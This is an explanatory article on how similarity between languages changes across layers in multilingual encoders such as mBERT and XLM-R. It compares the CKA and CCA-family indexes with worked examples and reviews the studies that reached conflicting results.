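# Layer-by-layer similarity between languages in multilingual language models, measured with centered kernel alignment (CKA)

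## Multilingual encoders and the question of a shared representation

A multilingual encoder is a neural network that uses one set of weights to turn text in many languages, often about a hundred, into vectors (lists of numbers) for tasks such as classifying documents or labelling words. Two of the best-known examples, mBERT and XLM-R, learned from ordinary text in each language, without translations. Yet when a sentence and its translation pass through such a network, their vectors resemble each other to a degree that varies by layer. Most studies find that similarity between languages rises up to the middle layers and falls towards the output. Researchers usually measure this similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of vectors arrange the same examples relative to one another. They study the pattern because it bears on whether a network trained this way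 develops a common code for meaning or a separate code for each language.

### How an encoder works

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the subword vocabulary. Frequent words have their own entries, and rarer words are split into pieces. A multilingual encoder has one vocabulary for all its languages, so some entries are shared by several languages. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-Lingual Representation?* (Wu, 2022) gives the example of "DNA", a single entry in mBERT's vocabulary that appears in both English and Chinese text.

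Each token starts as a vector that depends only on which entry it is and where it stands in the input. A stack of layers then rewrites that vector again and again. The design comes from the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Each layer of a transformer encoder does two things. In self-attention, every token takes in a weighted average of information from all the tokens in the input, with weights that the network computes from the vectors themselves. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the old vector outright. The layer adds the step's result to what came in and rescales the sum:

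output = LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))

Because of this addition, the vectors have the same number of coordinates at every layer, and each layer has exactly one vector per token. A token's vector at a given layer is its representation, or hidden state, at that layer. Each coordinate is a neuron, which can also be thought of as the list of values that coordinate takes over a set of sentences.

The network learns its weights by predicting missing tokens. In *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model uses the top-layer vector at each chosen position to assign a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the original token.

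Extending this training to a hundred languages only requires pooling their text. The objective doesn't involve translation. If anything, it rewards keeping languages apart near the output, because a model filling in a masked noun in a French sentence must predict "chien" rather than "dog".

### mBERT, XLM and XLM-R

Google released multilingual BERT (mBERT) in November 2018. It has 12 layers of 768 neurons and a vocabulary of about 120,000 subwords. Google trained it on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, oversampling the smaller Wikipedias. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) point out in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* that its input has no language marker, and that nothing in its training explicitly encourages translations to have similar representations. The model is still in use, and *Multilingual BERT language model for medical tasks* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely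 adopted models for transfer between languages.

Within months, Lample and Conneau (2019) introduced XLM in *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*. The model has 12 layers with 1,024 neurons each and was trained on the Wikipedias of 15 languages; a later version covers 100. One kind of XLM trains only on masked text in single languages, as mBERT does. The other also trains on pairs of translated sentences, joined end to end with words masked in both, so the model can use a French sentence to fill a gap in its English translation. This difference matters for any claim about what a model learned without translated text.

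XLM-R was trained without the translated pairs and at a larger scale. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) used more than two terabytes of filtered web text in 100 languages and a vocabulary of 250,000 subwords. The Base version has 12 layers of 768 neurons, the same as mBERT, and the Large version has 24 layers of 1,024. Like mBERT, XLM-R has no input that identifies the language of the text, whereas the original XLM adds a language-specific vector to its input.

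### Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer

These models drew attention because they were capable of zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. In this procedure, researchers fine-tune a model in one language, which means they continue training it on labelled examples of a task. They then use the model for the same task in another language, without giving it any task examples in that language.

Pires and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses the Arabic script, and tested it on Hindi, which uses Devanagari. It labelled 91% of the Hindi words correctly, although fine-tuning had included no labelled words in Devanagari. A tagger fine-tuned on Hindi itself reached 97%. Hindi and Urdu are an easy pair because they share most of their grammar and much of their everyday vocabulary. When fine-tuned on English, the model labelled only 49% of Japanese words correctly.

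Shared subwords, such as names and numbers, may help transfer between languages, but they cannot fully explain it. Pires and colleagues tested how well models found names of people, places and organisations across 16 languages, and compared the scores with the overlap in subwords. An English-only BERT scored near zero when transferring between languages with different scripts. mBERT's scores (F1, which combines precision and recall) stayed between 40% and 70% even for language pairs with almost no overlap.

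The result also held for tasks other than tagging. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, tested mBERT on five tasks covering 39 languages and found it competitive on each with the best published methods for zero-shot transfer, several of which relied on bilingual dictionaries or translated text.

The standard explanation for why a classifier trained on English can work in other languages predates mBERT. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) set it out in *XNLI*. If an encoder places an English sentence close to its translation, a classifier that has learned to sort English vectors will sort the translation correctly too. To get this alignment, they held an English encoder fixed and trained encoders for other languages to match its output on translated sentences. On the test of sentence understanding that accompanied the paper, the better of those systems averaged 65.6% across 15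 languages, where guessing would give about 33%. mBERT, trained without translations, did about as well, averaging 66.3% in Wu's experiments. The two systems also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using translations.

So either the closeness had arisen on its own, or transfer worked in some other way. *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) calls the success "particularly surprising" because there is no explicit alignment, and cites evidence that mBERT keeps language-specific information. Transfer is also incomplete. In *XTREME*, the benchmark of Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020), mBERT's accuracy on the same sentence-understanding task was on average 16.5 points lower in other languages than in English, and XLM-R's was 10.2 points lower. A model that treated a sentence identically in every language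 should show almost no gap.

### What "shared" could mean

Discussions of these results often use the term *interlingua*, which comes from machine translation and means a representation of meaning that is not specific to any language and from which a system could produce a sentence in any language. The weaker term *language-neutral* describes a representation or feature that depends on a sentence's meaning and not on its language, so a model can have some language-neutral features without having an interlingua.

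Both words conflate logically separate claims. Here v_en(s) is the vector of an English sentence s at some layer, and v_de(s) is the vector of its German translation.

**Same place.** Translations lie at the same point, or nearly: v_de(s) ≈ v_en(s). This is the condition in the argument about classifiers.

Two languages have the **same geometry** if the model arranges their sentences alike, even if one arrangement is shifted or rotated relative to the other. In that case, v_de(s) ≈ R·v_en(s) + b, where the rotation R and the shift b are the same for every sentence. Without rotation, b is the language offset, the difference between the average representations of the two languages.

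Languages share features when the same parts of the model serve the same function in each language. For example, a neuron that responds to negation in English would also respond to it in German, and later layers would use its output in the same way.

Two languages can have the same geometry even if translations are far apart or different neurons distinguish the same sentences. Suppose two neurons represent three English sentences as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and their German translations as (10, 10), (11, 10) and (10, 12). Each translation is far from its original, but the triangles are identical, and the first neuron separates the first sentence from the second in both languages. Rotating the English triangle by ninety degrees gives a third language, with points at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, 0). The geometry is still the same, but the first two sentences now differ in the second neuron instead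 of the first.

Pires and colleagues tested whether a single shift could map mBERT's sentence vectors from one language to another. They took 5,000 pairs of translated sentences, computed the average difference from an English vector to its German counterpart, and added that average to every English vector. The nearest German vector was then the correct translation more than half the time at all but the lowest layers. They described the representations as "separated in space" but sharing a common subspace.

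A shift of this kind does not necessarily hurt transfer. A linear classifier scores a vector as w·v + c, so the shift changes the score of every German sentence by the same amount, w·b. If the languages differ mostly in directions that have little weight in w, then w·b is close to zero. A rotation is more serious because it can move the distinction the classifier relies on into directions that have no weight in w.

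Representations of two languages can have similar geometry even when they come from separate networks. Wu describes earlier work in which researchers trained word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, separately for each language. The resulting spaces were so similar in shape that a linear map fitted on a small dictionary could match words in one language to their translations in the other. Later studies found weaker similarity, especially between distantly related languages. These models had no neurons in common, so the similarity could not mean that the same parts of a network did the same work in both languages. Similar sentence vectors also do not establish that two languages share features, because two sentences can have the same average vector even if their tokens are very different. CKA ignores shifts and rotations, so it tests whether languages share geometry, but not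 whether they share features or use the same parts of the network.

### The basic experiment

The raw material is a set of parallel sentences, that is, sentences in different languages that are translations of each other. Much of the work uses a handful of collections:

- **XNLI**, the corpus of Conneau and colleagues, has 7,500 pairs of sentences in English and professional translations into 14 other languages. Its actual purpose is to test whether a system can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each opening sentence appears in three pairs, so there are only 2,500 different ones.
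- **The XNLI extension** comes from Hu and colleagues, who ran the English test portion through a translation system to obtain the same sentences in 40 languages. Machine output is not quite a substitute for human translation: these test sets overestimated true accuracy by 2.4 points. Others have added single languages to XNLI, as *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) does for Burmese.
- **PUD**, the Parallel Universal Dependencies treebanks, offers 1,000 sentences from news and Wikipedia in some twenty languages, with grammatical annotation.
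- **FLORES** consists of sentences from Wikimedia sites that professionals translated from English, in its larger release into about 200 languages.

The experimenter runs each language's sentences through the model separately, so that no sentence can influence the vectors of its translation, and saves the token vectors at every layer. Translations rarely have the same number of tokens (the average length of the first sentence in each XNLI pair ranges from 16.8 tokens in one language to 27.6 in another), and their words do not line up one to one. The experimenter therefore has to reduce each sentence to a single vector, a step called pooling.

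Mean pooling averages the sentence's token vectors at that layer. CLS pooling takes the vector of [CLS], a special token that BERT-style models place at the start of every input. Fine-tuned classifiers commonly use this vector to make their predictions, and Lample and Conneau found that averaging worked no better for XLM after fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that BERT's [CLS] vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning, because it was trained to predict whether two passages follow one another. XLM and XLM-R are not trained on that task.

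After pooling, each layer yields two tables of numbers, one per language, with a row for every sentence and a column for every neuron. The rows are matched, so row 17 represents the same sentence in the English and Russian tables. An index such as CKA computes a single similarity score from the two tables, and repeating this for every layer gives a curve of similarity against depth. For mBERT the curve has 13 points, counting the initial vectors as layer 0.

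Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) used this method in *First Align, then Predict*, with PUD sentences, mean pooling that excluded special tokens, and CKA. They found that similarity between languages rose and then fell across the layers. They noted that this did not match the findings of Singh and colleagues (2019), who examined mBERT on natural language inference and reported no alignment between languages across its layers.

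## How CKA and CCA score two languages

The two studies that disagreed about mBERT used different indexes. Del and Fishel (2022) note in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* that Singh and colleagues used a variant of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical technique from 1936, whereas Muller and colleagues used CKA. Both indexes return a number between 0 and 1, but they ignore different discrepancies between the two languages' tables, which limits what a score can show.

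### Linear CKA

Let X be the English table of sentences by neurons at some layer, and Y the matching French table. The first step is centring, which means subtracting each neuron's average over the English sentences from its English values, and its average over the French sentences from its French values. Every column of both tables then averages zero. Linear CKA, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) define it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, is

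CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.

Each entry of YᵀX is the product of one French neuron's value and one English neuron's value, summed over the sentences. Apart from a constant factor, this is the two neurons' covariance, so it is far from zero if they rise and fall together or in opposition. The numerator is the sum of the squared entries over every pair of neurons. There are 589,824 such pairs for mBERT's 768 neurons, and a neuron's covariance with itself in the other language counts no more than its covariance with any other neuron. The denominator rescales the sum so that the score can't exceed 1.

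There is another way to read the same number. XXᵀ is a table with a row and a column for every sentence, and each entry is the dot product of two English sentence vectors. The entry is positive if both sentences depart from the English average in roughly the same direction, and negative if they depart in opposite directions. YYᵀ does the same for French. Kornblith and colleagues start from the identity

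‖YᵀX‖²_F = Σᵢⱼ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ

which makes CKA the cosine between the two sentence-by-sentence tables, each read as one long list of numbers. The score is high if sentences that are close together in English are also close together in French. At no point does the calculation measure the distance between a sentence and its translation.

CKA can also use other kernels, which replace the dot product with a different measure of how similar two sentences are. Kornblith and colleagues found that changing the kernel made little difference in most of their experiments, and the work on mBERT uses the linear version.

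### A worked example

In this example, a layer with two neurons encodes four English sentences and their French translations. The French vectors are the English ones rotated by 90 degrees and then shifted by (10, 10).

| Sentence | English | French | French after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (10, 12) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (10, 8) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (9, 10) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (11, 10) | (1, 0) |

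The English columns already average zero, so centring leaves them alone. Multiplying out the centred tables gives

- XᵀX = [8, 0; 0, 2], with norm √(64 + 4) = √68
- YᵀY = [2, 0; 0, 8], also with norm √68
- YᵀX = [0, −2; 8, 0], with squared norm 4 + 64 = 68

and CKA = 68 / (√68 · √68) = 1, the highest possible score.

Yet every French vector differs from its English counterpart, and the diagonal of YᵀX is zero, so each neuron's English and French values are uncorrelated. The nonzero entries are off the diagonal because the first English neuron matches the second French one, and the second English neuron matches the first French one with its sign reversed. The score is perfect because the sentence-by-sentence tables of dot products are identical. In both languages, sentence 1 has a dot product of 4 with itself, −4 with sentence 2, and 0 with the other two.

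Centring is necessary here because the dot products between uncentred French vectors all lie between 164 and 244. Most of that size comes from how far the French vectors as a group are from the origin, and little of it comes from how the sentences are arranged relative to each other.

### CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

CCA compares weighted sums of neurons. For two centred tables it works as follows:

1. Choose one set of weights w for the English neurons and another set s for the French neurons, so that Xw and Ys each give one number per sentence. Pick the weights that make the correlation between these two lists as high as possible. That correlation is ρ₁.
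2. Look for another pair of weighted sums with the highest possible correlation, ρ₂, on the condition that each is uncorrelated with the earlier sum from its own language.
3. Continue until there are as many correlations as neurons.
4. Average the correlations, or their squares, to get a single score.

*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) describes the standard way to compute these correlations without a search. The first step is to "whiten" each table, which removes the correlations between its neurons and gives every direction the same variance. The singular values of the covariance matrix between the two whitened tables are then ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. In the four-sentence example both correlations are 1, because each English neuron has a perfectly correlated counterpart in French.

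*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) brought CCA to the comparison of neural networks and describes it geometrically. A neuron is a vector with one coordinate per example. A layer is the subspace its neurons span, which consists of every pattern over the examples that a weighted sum of those neurons can produce. CCA measures how well two such subspaces align.

The averaging in step 4 is the weak point because it treats all directions as equally important. Raghu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 50-dimensional layer A and two 200-dimensional layers, B and C, which both contain the 50 dimensions of A. The other 150 dimensions are noise in B but useful information in C. CCA returns the same correlations for A and B as for A and C, although A captures everything that matters in B and only a quarter of what matters in C.

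Their remedy, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), discards the noise first. It applies a singular value decomposition to each table to find the directions along which the examples vary most, keeps enough of them to explain 99% of the variance, and runs CCA on those. In one of their image classifiers, 25 well-chosen directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 neurons of a layer.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), from Morcos and colleagues, keeps every direction but replaces the plain average with a weighted one. Let hᵢ be the i-th weighted sum that CCA finds in the English table, rescaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be the values of the j-th English neuron. The weight is

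αᵢ ∝ Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|

with the weights adding up to 1, and the score is Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ. A direction that accounts for much of the neurons' activity gets a large weight. When Morcos and colleagues built artificial representations with some shared signal and increasing amounts of unshared noise, the plain average fell well below the true similarity, while the projection-weighted score hardly moved. SVCCA came out in between. One oddity of PWCCA is that the weights come from only one of the two tables, so English compared with French can score differently from French compared with English.

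### CKA as a weighted form of CCA

CKA has weights too, and they are easy to write down. Let uᵢ be the directions of variation in English, as patterns over the sentences with length 1, and let λᵢ be the amount of variation along each. (Formally these are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of XXᵀ.) Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for French. Kornblith and colleagues show that, for two tables with p neurons each,

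mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / p

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Both formulas add up the squared overlaps between English and French directions, but CKA first multiplies each squared overlap by the variation along the English direction and the variation along the French direction. In the English example, the contrast between sentences 1 and 2 has λ = 8, and the contrast between sentences 3 and 4 has λ = 2. Where the languages agree, each λ is multiplied by itself, so the first contrast contributes 64 of the 68 points in CKA's numerator and the second contributes 4.

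Because of the weighting, CKA can be higher or lower than CCA. Suppose the Spanish vectors for the four sentences are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). They contain the same two contrasts as the English vectors, in the same neurons, but the second contrast is now larger. Every neuron correlates perfectly with its counterpart, so CCA gives 1. CKA gives (8·2 + 2·8)/68, or 0.47.

Now suppose the Polish vectors are (2, 0.7), (−2, 0.7), (0, −0.7) and (0, −0.7). Sentences 3 and 4 have the same vector, so they can't be told apart in Polish. Mean squared CCA drops to 0.5, but CKA is still 0.94 because the large contrast between sentences 1 and 2 remains.

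Something like the Polish case occurs in trained networks. Kornblith and colleagues found that two image classifiers agreed mostly along the few directions with the greatest variation. In the layer before the output, there were about ten such directions, the same as the number of classes. A high CKA is therefore weak evidence that two representations share fine distinctions, and a handful of neurons with very large variance can determine the score almost alone.

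### What each index ignores

Kornblith and colleagues classify indexes by the transformations that leave the score unchanged. They assume the tables are already centred, so their list does not include shifts. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) add shifts in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*.

| Index | Shift | Uniform scaling | Rotation | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
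| CCA | ignores | ignores | ignores | ignores |
| SVCCA | ignores | ignores | ignores | ignores only if the 99% cut keeps the same subspace |
| PWCCA | ignores | ignores | sensitive | sensitive |
| Linear CKA | ignores | ignores | ignores | sensitive |

"Rotation" here includes reflections and any reordering of the neurons. An invertible linear map is any linear mixing of neurons that another linear mixing can undo, such as multiplying one neuron's activations by 100. PWCCA is sensitive to rotation because its weights are sums of absolute values over neurons, which a rotation can change.

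CCA ignores all invertible linear maps, and Raghu and colleagues chose it partly because a network can compensate for such maps. The next layer usually begins by multiplying its input X by a table of weights W. If an invertible map A turned X into XA, replacing W with A⁻¹W would cancel A exactly, and the network's output would stay the same.

Kornblith and colleagues raise two objections, the first of which is a theorem. Suppose a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, and its table X has full rank, meaning that no example's vector is a weighted sum of the others. Then for any other full-rank table Y of the same size, there is an invertible map A such that XA = Y. We can construct A by adding rows to both tables until they are square, invertible matrices X′ and Y′, and setting A = X′⁻¹Y′. An index that is unaffected by invertible maps must give X and Y the same score against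 any third table, so it can't distinguish any full-rank representation from any other.

The theorem matters for languages because collections of parallel sentences can be small. PUD has 1,000 sentences, and XLM-R Large has 1,024 neurons per layer. Unless many of those neurons are redundant, plain CCA would give any two languages a perfect score, even if the French sentences were shuffled. mBERT, with 768 neurons per layer, is just below the limit. After centring, each language's neurons span up to 768 of the 999 available dimensions. Two 768-dimensional subspaces must share at least 537 dimensions, so at least 537 of the 768 correlations are exactly 1, and their average is at least about 0.70 whether or not the sentences are translations. CKA has no such threshold, but small samples inflate it too, a bias that *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) also mentions.

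The second objection is that stretching a representation changes what the network goes on to learn, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, learns fastest along the directions in which its input varies most. Rotating the representation does not have this effect, at least in the simple linear case. Networks trained from different random starting weights also end up with representations that vary most along similar directions. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that the amount of variation along a direction is informative, and that a similarity index should ignore rotations but not arbitrary stretching.

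They then tested the indexes on a problem with a known answer. They trained ten image classifiers of identical design from different starting weights, and used each index to find the layer in one network most similar to a given layer in another. The best match should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified this layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for PWCCA and at most 15.1% for any version of CCA or SVCCA.

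This result did much to make CKA the default, but it doesn't fully apply to language models. In the same paper, Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, using 75,804 tokens, and every index passed. For vectors taken after the residual addition, mean squared CCA identified the right sublayer 95.2% of the time and linear CKA 73.6%. CCA is therefore a reasonable index for transformers when there are enough examples, and a disagreement between CCA and CKA doesn't necessarily mean that CCA is wrong.

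### One network, two languages

All these tests compare different networks, which is what the indexes were designed for. Two separately trained networks have no common coordinate system, so the fifth neuron of one does not correspond to the fifth neuron of the other. A useful index therefore cannot depend on how the neurons are numbered, or on an overall shift or rotation between the two networks' activations.

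Comparing two languages in a multilingual encoder involves only one network, so the fifth neuron is the same neuron for English and French, and the next layer multiplies its value by the same weights. If French vectors are shifted or rotated relative to English ones, that difference reflects how the model treats French, but CKA ignores it.

Centring subtracts each language's own average, which removes the offset between languages before they are compared. A model that kept every language in a separate region of the space would therefore score no lower for it. Real models do have such offsets. *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) reports that subtracting each language's mean made mBERT's languages considerably harder to identify and translations much easier to find. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) isolates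 the offset in the same way in recent models that process images and text. Researchers who want to map one language onto another have to handle the offset explicitly because, as *Cross-lingual Alignment Methods for Multilingual BERT* (2020) explains, a rotation alone cannot align two sets of vectors that have different centres.

A rotation between languages has just as little effect on CKA, and it can harm zero-shot transfer more. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) explain precisely why in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. Given a target, which is any assignment of one number to each sentence, we can fit one linear readout (a weighted sum of neurons) to predict it from the English vectors and another to predict it from the French vectors. The agreement between the two sets of predictions, averaged over random targets and normalised, equals linear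 CKA if the fitting penalises large weights, and the mean squared CCA if it penalises large outputs instead.

So CKA describes two readouts, each fitted to its own language, whereas zero-shot transfer fits one readout to English and applies it unchanged to French. In the four-sentence example, the languages have a CKA of 1, but an English readout that separates sentence 1 from sentence 2 can't separate them in French. It relies on the first neuron, which has the values 2 and −2 in English but 10 for both sentences in French. A readout fitted to French would separate them using the second neuron.

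Del and Fishel object to CKA because a classifier calibrated on English values needs the values for other languages to converge on the English ones, and matching geometry does not guarantee that. Their alternative, average neuron-wise correlation (ANC), correlates each neuron with itself across the two languages and would give the rotated French vectors a score of 0.

### Same place, same geometry or shared features

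A high CKA supports only one of the three possible meanings of "shared", that two languages have the same geometry. It supports this only for the sampled sentences, and mainly for the directions with the most variation. Uniform scaling doesn't change CKA, so one language's sentence representations could be spread twice as far apart as the other's.

The score stays the same if all of one language's vectors are rotated and shifted together, so a high score does not show that translations have nearly the same vectors. A clearly low CKA is evidence that they don't, because nearly identical vectors would produce a score close to 1.

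A high score also does not establish that languages share features. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) computed CKA between BERT models that they had trained separately, each on a single language. The models had no neurons in common, yet their similarity was only slightly lower than that of models trained on both languages together. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* notes more generally that CKA and related measures were never meant to show that two systems work by the same mechanism.

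A low score does not rule out shared features either. In the Spanish example, every neuron shows the same contrast as in English, and CKA is 0.47 only because the contrasts differ in size. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can even tend to zero for some pairs of representations that support exactly the same function.

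## Layerwise measurements in mBERT and XLM-R

The method of comparing languages within one network came from machine translation. In *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019) trained a single transformer on 25 billion sentence pairs to translate between English and 102 other languages. Earlier work had used SVCCA to compare networks or layers that received the same input, but they kept the network fixed and varied the language. They ran nearly 3,000 sentences, each available in every language, through the model, averaged each sentence's token vectors, and computed SVCCA between languages at every layer.

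A translation model of this type has an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation. When the model translated into English, the source languages became more similar from the bottom of the encoder to the top, though they were still far from perfectly aligned at the top. When it translated out of English, a marker in front of each sentence specified the target language, and the representations of the same English sentence for different targets grew further apart with each encoder layer. Similarity at a layer therefore depends partly on what the model has to output, which for mBERT is a word in the language of the input.

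### Falling similarity and a family tree

Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019) tested whether mBERT contains an interlingua (*BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*). They reasoned that if it did, each layer should remove more language-specific information and keep the meaning, so similarity between languages should rise with depth.

Singh and colleagues used the uncased version of mBERT, which converts text to lower case and covers 102 languages. (The cased version covers 104, according to Hugging Face's *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*.) Each input was a pair of sentences from XNLI, with a [CLS] token before the first sentence and a [SEP] separator token between the two. They kept only the [CLS] vector and treated it as a summary of the whole input, because a classifier fine-tuned on XNLI bases its answer on that vector. This produced a table for each language with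 15,000 rows, one per example, and 768 columns. They compared the tables with PWCCA.

The study covered 28 languages. Fourteen were the XNLI languages other than Thai, which was not in the uncased model's training data. Singh and colleagues used Google Translate to add 14 more, including Azerbaijani and Uzbek. XNLI has only 7,500 professionally translated examples per language, so at least half of the text in every language except English must have been machine-translated.

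Similarity between English and each of five other languages was highest in the first layers, then fell steadily until the last layer, where it jumped back up. The decline remained after Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on XNLI. They attribute the final jump to the classifier on top of the model, which has only three possible answers and therefore pushes all languages towards the same three points. This could explain the jump in the fine-tuned models, but it also occurs in the pretrained model, which has no such classifier. A similar explanation might still work there, because pretraining uses the [CLS] vector to predict whether one passage follows another, a task with only two possible answers.

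Singh and colleagues concluded from the decline that mBERT "partitions representations for each language" and is not an interlingua. They speculated that the features separating the languages in deeper layers relate to syntax and grammar.

They also computed PWCCA between every pair of languages at each layer and applied hierarchical clustering to the scores. Clustering joins the two most similar languages into a group, averages the group's similarity to each remaining language, and repeats until one tree contains all the languages. The tree for layer 6 closely resembled linguists' family tree of these languages. The North Germanic languages formed one group and the West Germanic languages another, and the two groups then joined. English, a Germanic language with much French and Latin vocabulary, fell between the Germanic and Romance branches, and at most layers it joined the Romance side.

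The trees for layers 6 to 12 were almost identical, while those for layers 1 to 5 had more errors. For example, they often separated Kazakh, which appears in Cyrillic script in this data, from its relatives Turkish, Azerbaijani and Uzbek. To find out why, Singh and colleagues left the model aside and counted how many tokens each pair of languages had in common. They did this for three ways of splitting the text, and built a tree from each set of counts:

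- With mBERT's own subwords, the tree was almost the same as those from the model's early layers, and already fairly close to the real family tree.
- With whole words, the Germanic and Romance languages ended up in completely different parts of the tree.
- With single characters, all languages in Latin script ended up together, whatever their family.

They argue that a shared subword vocabulary gives mBERT a strong bias towards the historical relationships between languages before it has processed any context. Deeper layers then keep and refine this arrangement.

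### Similarity that rises first

Muller and colleagues got a very different curve when they computed CKA on 1,000 pairs of mean-pooled PUD sentences. They tested both pretrained mBERT and versions they had fine-tuned for parsing, part-of-speech tagging and named entity recognition.

CKA between English and Russian rose until layer 5, where it reached 0.781 for the parsing and tagging models and 0.782 for the named-entity recognition model, and then declined. The pretrained model followed the same pattern, so the alignment must have come from pretraining and survived fine-tuning on English. The other languages showed the same trend. Muller and colleagues interpret the curve as two stages, in which the lower layers align languages and the upper layers make predictions. They support this with experiments on re-initialised layers and with correlations between similarity and transfer.

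They left the conflict with Singh and colleagues' results to future work, but noted that natural language inference is a more "high-level" task than theirs. The task can't fully explain the conflict, because Singh and colleagues found the decline in a model that had not been fine-tuned. The two studies also differed in the version of mBERT, the text, the number of sentences per input, the pooling and the index, any of which could have produced the disagreement.

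### Changing the pooling and the index

Del and Fishel (2021), in *Establishing Interlingua in Multilingual Language Models*, first repeated the earlier experiment. Using [CLS] vectors, PWCCA, five language pairs and 15,000 examples per language, they found the same decline in similarity. They then replaced the [CLS] vectors with averages over all tokens and changed nothing else. Similarity now increased with depth, peaked at around layer 8 and fell slightly afterwards.

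The same happened when they applied plain CCA, SVCCA and CKA to the averaged vectors, and the rise was clearest with SVCCA and CKA. They concluded that the choice of sentence representation determines whether mBERT looks like an interlingua. But they had tested the [CLS] vectors only with PWCCA, so the choice of similarity index might have mattered just as much.

Del and Fishel's later paper on ANC suggests that it did. They report that simply replacing PWCCA with SVCCA or CKA in Singh and colleagues' experiment also gives a result in line with other studies. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute the disagreement to the pooling. Both statements can be true if the steady decline appears only when PWCCA is used with [CLS] vectors.

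Del and Fishel also give a reason to prefer averaging the token vectors. Pretraining requires the [CLS] vector to represent the input only at the last layer. In the layers below, the relevant information may be spread over all the tokens, and an average includes some of it from each.

*How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* gives the argument some support. It reports that averaged vectors were better than [CLS] vectors for finding a sentence's translation, and that accuracy varied with the layer.

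### What the [CLS] vector contains in early layers

The architecture is another reason to expect little from [CLS] vectors in the early layers. At layer 0, [CLS] is always the same token in the same position, so its vector is identical for every sentence in every language. Centring then sets every entry in the table to zero, and CKA becomes 0/0. From layer 1 onwards the vector includes information from the other tokens, but each mBERT layer adds only twelve weighted averages of them, combined and passed through one small feed-forward network.

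If the early [CLS] vectors contain so little, their PWCCA may be high because they mostly reflect rough properties that survive translation, such as input length, punctuation, names and numbers. The vectors for two languages could then match closely in the little that varies, without representing the sentences' meaning in similar ways. Del and Fishel did not test this explanation directly, but the results in *ContraSim* (Rahamim and Belinkov, 2023) fit it well.

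Rahamim and Belinkov tested how reliably a similarity index recognises translations. They divided XNLI sentences into batches of eight and computed CKA between each batch and its translation into another language, and between the same batch and ten wrong batches. They counted a success if the true translation scored highest. Guessing would succeed one time in eleven, or about 9%. In a harder version, the wrong batches consisted of sentences whose vectors at that layer were especially similar to those of the correct sentences. They used English, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish, and the cased version of mBERT.

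| Model and pooling | Wrong batches | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, [CLS] | random | 71.7% | 92.6% (layer 4) | 86.4% |
| mBERT, [CLS] | similar | 20.1% | 56.1% (layer 8) | 52.8% |
| mBERT, mean | random | 87.7% | 95.9% (layer 6) | 90.8% |
| mBERT, mean | similar | 67.6% | 78.2% (layer 5) | 72.7% |
| XLM-R | random | 89.7% | 96.6% (layer 7) | 80.7% |
| XLM-R | similar | 60.6% | 71.7% (layer 7) | 26.5% |

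At layer 1, CKA on [CLS] vectors identified the right batch 72% of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 20% of the time when they were similar. The vectors therefore carry some information shared by a sentence and its translation, but it is coarse. With averaged vectors, accuracy at this layer fell only from 88% to 68%. Averaged vectors also did better than [CLS] vectors at every layer in both versions of the test. The [CLS] vectors were weakest in layers 1 to 4, where accuracy against similar alternatives never exceeded 42%, compared with 49% to 56% in the layers above. Yet Singh and colleagues had measured the highest similarity in the early layers.

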